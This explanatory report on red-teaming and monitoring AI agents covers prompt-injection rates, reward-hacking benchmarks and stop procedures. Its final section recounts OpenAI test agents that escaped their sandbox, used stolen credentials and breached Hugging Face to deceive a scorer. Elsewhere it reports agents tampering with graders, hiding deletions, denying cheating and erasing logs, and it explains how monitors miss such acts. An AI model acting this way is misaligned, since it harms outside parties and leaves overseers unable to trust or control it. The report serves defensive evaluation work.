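| Tool misuse | A vague request to "tidy up" tempts the agent to delete shared files | A file outside the project is gone |

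For an agent that reads outside material, indirect injection probably deserves the most effort. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for that model, which failed to resist 0.01% of direct injections and 2.87% of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Indirect injection can also work without any action by the user. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data in this way.

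### Automated sweeps and human testers

In an automated sweep, a program sends the product hundreds or thousands of attacks and records the results. Some programs use a second model to write new variants of the attacks. A sweep is good at finding known weaknesses across many wordings, and it can repeat each attack often enough to measure how often it succeeds. It also finds the easy flaws before human testers, whose time is more expensive, begin work.

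A test built from a fixed set of attacks will miss any that its designers didn't think to include. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic approval mode in Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. The two results are compatible because Rehberger looked for an attack outside the firm's 72 scenarios.

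The best evidence on human testers comes from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants in its March and April 2025 challenge with AISI made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 succeeded. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people took part and that they broke every system. One attack used several stages of injected text to make an agent disclose another patient's medical record.

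Both models and attackers have improved since then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results launched on 1 December 2026, includes results from 5.7 million attempted attacks by 4,508 people on 26 models. About 2.8% succeeded, compared with 3.4% in 2025, but the difference doesn't show a trend because the models, targets and people all changed. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says that "ignore previous instructions" once worked alone, whereas attackers now write elaborate passages that look to the model like instructions or ordinary context. His remarks appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

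Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people, about a quarter, achieved at least one break. A clean report from a single tester may therefore reflect the tester's skill more than the product's security. Competitions avoid this problem by attracting many people and paying for results. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for a new round aimed at agents.

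Manual and automated red-teaming work best together. A person finds a new attack, and a program then repeats and varies it to measure how often it works. Gray Swan does this on a large scale by collecting attacks from its competitions and using them in its automated benchmarks.

### Grading, fixing and retesting

Planted data makes grading much easier. If a fake customer record turns up on the testers' server, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote about it. Other cases need judgement, and testers with thousands of transcripts usually have an AI grader read most of them. AISI used one to look for cheating in its evaluations. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it would miss. Because it may still miss some, AISI treats its results as lower bounds. A buyer can ask a tester for its grader's rates of false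 alarms and missed cases.

Testers should rank the attacks they find by how much damage each can do as well as by how often it works. An attack that works one time in a hundred but exposes every customer's record matters more than one that makes the agent swear half the time.

The most reliable fix is often to limit what the agent can do. If it only reads the customer database, its account doesn't need write permission, and without that permission the agent can't change a record, however an attack is worded. Filtering incoming text is less reliable, but Anthropic still scans results from networked tools before the model reads them. Once a poisoned result has caused an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

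A retest repeats the original attack, tries variants of it and runs ordinary tasks to check that the product still works. It also needs enough runs to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Suppose 12 of 500 malicious instructions succeeded before a fix and six of 500 afterwards. The success rate has halved, but a drop of that size would occur roughly one time in ten even if the fix did nothing.

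### Attack success rate

For single attempts, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. For *k* attempts, it is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves at least once in *k* tries. A goal might be to make the agent send out a planted password.

Confusing the success rate per attempt with the chance of at least one success in several attempts can make a result look far better or worse than it is. InternetUA reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of failing to resist at least one of 15 different attacks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the same result as success in 94.3% of 15 attempts, which would mean that about 14 of the 15 worked. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, a success rate of about 17% each would produce the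 94.3% figure.

Testers also differ over what counts as one attempt. The totals from the 2025 competition give a success rate of 3.4%, but Towards AI's *actual status of ai agents safety in short not good* lists rates for four categories of behaviour, from 7.0% for conflicting objectives to 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality. Those rates can't average 3.4%, so the two sources must use different denominators. According to the same article, nearly all the agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts, which is more useful to someone whose agent faces a persistent attacker.

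Anthropic's prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.7, mentioned earlier, show how the two rates relate. They come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark: about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. If each attempt were independent and had the same 0.1% chance, the rate after 100 would be

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

At first sight this is odd, because an attacker who learns from failure ought to do better than one who doesn't.

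Rounding could explain the whole difference. "About 0.1%" might be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and those rates would give a 4.9% and a 13.9% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

Another possible reason is that some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Suppose that 8% of the goals have a 1.25% chance of success on each try, and the other 92% are impossible. The average success rate for one try is still 0.1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has achieved about 72% of the easy goals and none of the rest, or 5.7% of the total. Any such variation in difficulty makes the total lower than the 9.5% expected if all goals were equally hard, because achieving the same goal again doesn't add to the total.

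The attempts may also depend on one another. If the model rejects an attack, it will probably reject a slightly reworded copy, so 100 related attempts are less likely to include a success than 100 unrelated ones. Adaptation raises the chance of success when the attacker learns from each refusal. The published figures show only the net result of these effects, so they don't show that adaptation is useless.

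A buyer should choose *k* based on how many tries the product allows an attacker. Somebody who can email an agent all day gets far more than 100 tries, so the 5–6% is not an upper limit. Limiting the number of tries, as banks do with card PINs, would help, but this is hard to do when the attacks arrive inside web pages and documents.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no failures in 500 runs can say that the rate is probably below 0.6%, but not that it is zero.

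Testers can use the same formula to work out how many runs they need. They need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once. With 10,000 runs, they would miss it 37% of the time. Failures this rare still matter, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests showed.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions the product will face in use. In the test that Heaton describes, 720 runs without a success give an upper bound of about 0.4%. But a tester learns less from ten repeats of one scenario than from ten different scenarios. If each scenario nearly always ends the same way, the test amounts to 72 runs, and the bound rises to about 4%. Neither bound applies to Rehberger's attack, because an attacker doesn't draw attacks at random from the tester's list.

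Averages also hide rare failures. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running an agent many times on each task and publishing the mean along with the worst case, the spread and how often serious security failures occur.

### Gray Swan's figures on cheating

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. Gray Swan's tracker includes a benchmark for one form of this, reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. According to Faisal, the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished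 without reporting the deletion.

The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
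| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Only the large gaps are convincing. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over the best Gemini 4 model, at 8.0%, could be partly luck. An average over scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in one of them. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as one that cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can check whether the cheating is concentrated.

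These figures measure how an agent behaves when it has an ordinary job and a chance to cheat, not how well it resists attackers. The ranking for resistance is quite different. On the indirect-injection benchmark, two of the Gemini 4 models did best, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, and the Claude models were close behind. A low cheating score also doesn't mean that the agent does its work well, since an agent that gave up on every hard task would never cheat.

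Cheating also depends heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents went on to cheat. Companies that plan to run agents in teams should therefore test them that way.

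It is still unclear whether cheating on small tasks predicts something worse. Cawley (2026) quotes the view that it does in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. That is a reason to treat a high score as a warning, but it doesn't let anyone calculate from 4.1% on the benchmark how often an agent would cheat with a company's accounts.

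### How results mislead

A grader that checks only the final answer will reward cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test's own infrastructure. One model's score was about five times what it would have been without cheating.

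Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier NIST finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The gap is partly due to different denominators, since the 0.3% is a share of all logs, while the new audit's most striking figure, 37.1%, is a share of passes. CAISI, the NIST centre that published such a transcript review, also used old data collected for other purposes, and warns that its figures measure what its tool detected, not how often models cheat.

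The strictest prompt telling models not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and some switched from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning. The number of transcripts implies one run per combination of model, challenge and prompt, so chance may explain some of those four increases.

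Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for checking. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models AISI tested would not admit to cheating afterwards. Agents can also attack the grader, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes some that worked together to fool an automated scorer. Other agents may mislead the grader by accident. In an invented example from Abdelnabi and colleagues, an agent's faulty testing program crashes, and the grader credits the agent with finding a flaw in the target.

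A model may be able to identify a test or may have been trained for it. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite agents that, after working through about 30 million tokens of a web-research benchmark, began to identify it and searched online for its specification. Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's format, which may raise its score even if it has never seen the questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, but this leaves outsiders less to check, so buyers have to trust the firm more. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

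The tested system may differ from the one a buyer will use. Tests with safeguards off overstate what an ordinary customer could get from a model, but a test that understates this is more dangerous for a buyer. For example, a vendor may test its chat product with every filter running, then quote the result to a company that will use the same model through an API without some of those filters. The company's tools and permissions also differ from the vendor's. A test report should therefore list the filters, system prompt, tools and permissions that were active.

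Finally, the model may have changed since the test. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so a score for one would have been badly wrong for the other. The newer model was better here, but a buyer can't count on that. Gray Swan's newest reports cover five models in nine days of November 2026, which suggests how quickly a score can become outdated. The tools can change too. Anthropic notes that a remotely hosted tool may behave differently at any time after a customer approves it. A buyer can ask the vendor to name the exact model version in the report and to give notice before replacing it. The buyer can also keep the successful attacks from the last exercise and rerun them the day the new version arrives.

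## Watching a test run and stopping it

A tester who reads transcripts only after a test may learn of an attack on a real company weeks too late to stop it. Anthropic admits that before July 2026 it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for measuring common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If six runs in a large batch go badly wrong, a random 10% sample has a 53% chance of missing all six.

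### What each record reveals

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections to systems outside the scope; unusually large transfers | The content of encrypted traffic; misuse of a permitted service | Within seconds |
| Host activity | Attempts to gain administrator rights; unexpected programs | Events inside a virtual machine, if the sensors are outside it | Within seconds |
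| Tool calls | The exact command the agent wants to run | What a script does once it has started | Before the action, if the harness waits for a verdict |
| Transcript | How a series of harmless-looking steps adds up | Little, but it takes a long time to read | Minutes during a run, or days afterwards |
| Written reasoning | What the agent is trying to do, and whether it thinks its target is real | Anything the model does not write down | As the model writes |
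| The model's internal activity | Patterns that developers have linked to misbehaviour | Patterns nobody has looked for; most outside testers have no access to it | At every token |

The harness is a convenient place to intervene because every tool call passes through it before being executed. Anthropic has built a classifier for its own evaluations that checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

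Some misbehaviour is visible only over many steps. The bug-fixing agent might send out customer records by reading a settings file, compressing a folder and uploading a build file, even though each step is ordinary on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories (sequences of actions) before restoring limited access.

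Written reasoning can make a reviewer's job much easier. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. The model wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident likewise found that agents trying to deceive automated graders wrote about it very openly in their reasoning.

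A monitor can't count on such openness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Training models on their written reasoning may make the problem worse by teaching them to hide what they are really thinking. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. An outside tester can't tell from the transcripts whether a model was trained this way and has to ask the developer.

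The records need protection from the agent. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their message logs, but OpenAI observed no attempt that changed the copies its graders and monitors read.

### When permitted behaviour looks like an attack

Ordinary security software looks for port scans, password guessing and the use of stolen credentials, all of which an agent in an offensive-cyber test is instructed to carry out. The firm Irregular reports that existing monitoring products, and most classifiers, flag the majority of an agent's legitimate attacks. Most of the break-ins in its tests came hundreds of turns into a run, where they are easily lost among these alerts. The logs are too large for people to read in full, and the firm typically has 48–72 hours to finish an evaluation.

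Longer runs also produce more false alarms. If a monitor judges each action separately and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it has an 85% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 1,900 actions, about the length of the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package.

A monitor works better if it checks whether each action is within the scope of the test, because a scan of a practice server and a scan of a real company may differ only in the address. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitor the scope and have it follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the test.

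Part of this monitor can be very simple in a closed test. Irregular's intended target had internal addresses, so a rule that flagged any connection to a public address would probably have caught the first out-of-scope step. Such a rule helps little when the test deliberately allows internet access. In AISI's July test, the model was allowed to download a tool from GitHub but not to attack a project there, so a monitor had to distinguish between the two. When outside testers want internet access for an unreleased model, Anthropic now assesses with them whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

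OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no permitted task requires the agent to touch. One might be a fake administrator account on the host computer. A tripwire raises few false alarms because an agent that stays within its scope has no reason to touch it. It has to sit outside the practice network, because inside it the agent may have instructions to steal every password it finds. A tripwire that isn't triggered is only weak evidence that the agent stayed contained, since the agent can get out by a route that doesn't pass it.

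### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare enough. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins. Imagine a monitor that catches all six and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

false alarms = 1% × 141,000 = 1,410

total alerts = 1,410 + 6 = 1,416

share of alerts that are real = 6 ÷ 1,416 ≈ 0.4%

One person spending ten minutes on each alert would need about 236 hours, or nearly six working weeks, to check them all. That person would dismiss about 200 alerts on average before reaching the first real one, and might by then be dismissing them out of habit. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

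For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one run in 23,500. AI reviewers don't seem close to that rate. Hall and Thompson had several models review agent transcripts that people had labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. A 5% rate would produce 7,050 false alarms in Anthropic's 141,006 runs. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

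In staged review, a monitor that is cheap to run reads everything and passes only its alerts to slower, more expensive monitors, which reduces the human workload. The figures below continue the example, with assumed accuracy for the later stages and no missed cases.

| Stage | Runs it reads | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor, wrongly flags 1% | 141,006 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
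| Stronger model, clears 95% of the false alarms | 1,416 | About 71 | 8% |
| Investigating agent, clears 90% of the rest | About 77 | About 7 | 46% |

People now have about 13 alerts to check, and nearly half are real. The saving in computing costs is also large. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the Hugging Face incident, or around $300 for each of its roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those transcripts were exceptionally long, and METR also analysed a huge message board. At that price, careful review of all 141,006 runs would cost more than $40 million, compared with about $440,000 for the 1,416 alerts.

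But each stage can also discard real cases. If three stages each catch 90% of the real cases that reach them, together they catch only 73%, so the first stage should have a low threshold for alerts. The stages may also miss the same cases. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when reviewing a transcript, often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. A reviewer like that might accept an agent's claim that a real company is part of a simulation. Using a different developer's model at one stage may help, but that model should be tested first. In Hall and Thompson's study, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs.

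### OpenAI's alert and shutdown rules

OpenAI reorganised its monitoring along these lines after July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, lists four automated layers that operate before a human responds. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it covers. In August, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for any use of the Astra models with tools.

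OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The Next Web reports that the run stops at that point, but according to OpenAI's wording, staff still have to stop it. The company is working on a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

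OpenAI also plans to add more sensors to host computers and to use tools that can halt all tests of a given type of workload, agent or task at once. It was still developing these tools when it published its technical report.

The pause rule is probably the most useful change, because it makes whoever wants to continue a test justify continuing. In June, on-call staff had traced an alert to a cyber evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.

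The two 30-minute periods can still add up to an hour, and the first begins only when the monitor detects something. That may be too long, since the malicious package that Mythos 5 published did its damage in about an hour. Anthropic's classifier avoids the delay by blocking the action before alerting a person. But a blocking monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have ended 1,410 legitimate runs in the earlier example. Those would probably have been among the more aggressive runs, so the model would have looked weaker than it was. Testers who use automatic blocking should report how many runs it ended.

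OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its detection of that kind of behaviour, so the monitor might do worse on something unfamiliar. It is also unclear from "more than a day" whether the page would have come before the agents reached the internet, which happened about three days before the breach. The page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run.

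### Watching agents in everyday use

Companies that use agents for ordinary work face a similar problem, with fewer staff to watch the agents. Anthropic's automated approval mode for Claude Code, described earlier, catches about 83% of actions that overstep. If an agent oversteps five times and each catch is independent of the others, the mode will catch all five about 39% of the time.

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking permission about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often mid-task. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only while they can follow what the agent is doing, which becomes harder as its commands grow more complicated or several agents work at once.

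Stronger isolation can also make it harder for a company to monitor what a system is doing. Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for suspicious programs. When Claude Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, that software detected only a single hypervisor process and could not inspect anything inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring.

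Testers can put sensors inside a virtual machine, but an agent that takes over the machine can switch the sensors off. Sending each record immediately to a separate computer that the agent can't reach helps, as does treating a sudden stop in the records as an alert. A monitor at the network exit keeps working even if the agent takes over the virtual machine.

### A stop procedure

The test's organisers should settle the following steps before the first run, along with names and telephone numbers.

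| When | What to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| At a serious alert | Block all outgoing traffic from the test network, then freeze the machines | The person on watch, without asking permission |
| Within 30 minutes | Unless the alert is certainly false, halt all runs with the same task, model or shared services, and revoke every credential the agents could reach | The test lead and a security engineer |
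| The same day | Copy the evidence, look for anything the agents left elsewhere, and warn the owners of affected systems | The security team and a named contact for outsiders |
| Before restarting | Establish how the agents got out, and repeat the network checks | A manager who did not run the test |

The person on watch needs the authority to stop a run without anyone else's approval, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only time and computing power. Someone more senior should decide whether to restart. OpenAI is also specifying in advance who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

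The first step in stopping a run is to cut the outgoing connection, which protects outsiders by blocking traffic from the practice targets as well as the agent's own machine. The block belongs on a firewall that the agent can't change. Switching off the model is not enough, because programs the agent started will keep running without it. At Hugging Face, a script the agents had planted checked for new commands every five seconds.

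Freezing a virtual machine preserves its memory, which deletion would destroy. The team should also keep the disk, the full transcripts including the model's reasoning, the network and proxy logs, the prompt, the configuration and the exact model version. It should copy anything the agents stored elsewhere before anyone removes it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account the agents had used, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

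Cleaning up matters because later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key left in the package cache and used it to regain administrator access.

The owners of affected systems should hear about an incident first, since they may not have noticed it, like the victims Anthropic contacted in July. The model's developer, the testing firm and the maker of any software with a newly discovered flaw also need to know. OpenAI reported a flaw in the package cache to its maker, JFrog, a day after taking the compromised cache offline. Irregular recommends that organisations agree in advance how to share transcripts, which may contain working attacks and a victim's data.

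Fixing the first flaw is not enough to justify restarting a test. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after blocking the routes it had found, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

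## How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026

The tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July led within a week to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had been misusing the same shared software since the spring, and staff had noticed signs of the misuse at least three times.

### The test environment

Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a flaw in a program, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack and retrieve a flag. OpenAI gave each run its own container inside a virtual machine, with no direct connection to the internet. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package cache that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

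OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The two models in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to METR, that model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

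### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but accidentally saved a file in Artifactory. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. More agents found such notes and added their own. This message board required no hacking, because the shared credential let the agents write where others could read.

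By 26 May, information on the board had helped agents find a flaw that let them use Artifactory to contact outside websites. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment that allowed some web access found six Hugging Face users' access tokens online and used them to build a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking the relay to the July attack, but the relay did show, six weeks before the attack, that the agents would use strangers' credentials.

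OpenAI started training the persistent research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and could benefit from the messages that earlier models had left.

On 26 June, agents used a second flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to post messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, until it crashed late on 4 July.

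While restoring the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders took Artifactory offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and started a fresh copy, which also wiped the message board. Three attempts to reach outside sites through the new copy failed on 6 July. The cyber tests resumed the next day.

### The attack on Hugging Face

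OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, many of which ran for days. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that METR examined, an agent loaded a public web page through the rebuilt Artifactory.

The message board returned the same day. Agents could no longer leave notes in the old way, so they created folders in Artifactory and wrote messages in the folder names. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program threw away the output it needed, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

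On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines hosting their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out by exploiting Artifactory instead. Unlike the AISI and Irregular incidents, this was a true sandbox escape.

Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left accessible online. They used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

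On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal credentials. That afternoon, another agent got the servers to run its commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers and copied four private code repositories.

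Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and that they ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. These failures did little to protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents were trying at once and sharing whatever worked.

The attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process killed the runs. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so the shutdown was probably luck.

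### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material.

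On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's agents were still attacking the research network at the time. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

Agents did some of their worst damage inside OpenAI during those five and a half hours. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, took control of a machine running Artifactory, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. One agent completed its original hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began.

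OpenAI linked its test agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and announced this the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had moved through its network until they reached a machine with internet access. The August technical report describes a more direct route, in which Artifactory itself sent the agents' requests. On 28 July, OpenAI added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

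### What the agents wanted

Two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately from OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board at the height of the attack.

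The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. But according to its published description, ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, and the agents had been told in their instructions that other methods would fail. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the scorer's source code or records of earlier runs.

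METR and Redwood had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier run could reveal both how the scorer worked and the solutions.

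OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer never made the second check. An agent could have received full marks without all this effort by submitting the flag it had calculated.

By cooperating, the agents did things that METR thinks a single agent of the same ability probably could not have done. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers whose budgets were running low for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' own tasks. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But agents also sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to wait.

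Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account. METR and Redwood found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought that it was not their task or saw no way to do it. A test harness could easily include a reporting channel, although these agents' behaviour gives little reason to expect that many would use it.

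### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI says that looking up solutions was a primary driver of the attack, whereas METR and Redwood put more weight on the scorer. This is mostly a difference of emphasis, because OpenAI also describes the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer. OpenAI also gives more space to the agents that refused or argued. METR and Redwood mention several of these cases but conclude that ethical concerns very rarely changed what agents did. Their conclusion seems the better summary, since over 90% of active agents joined in.

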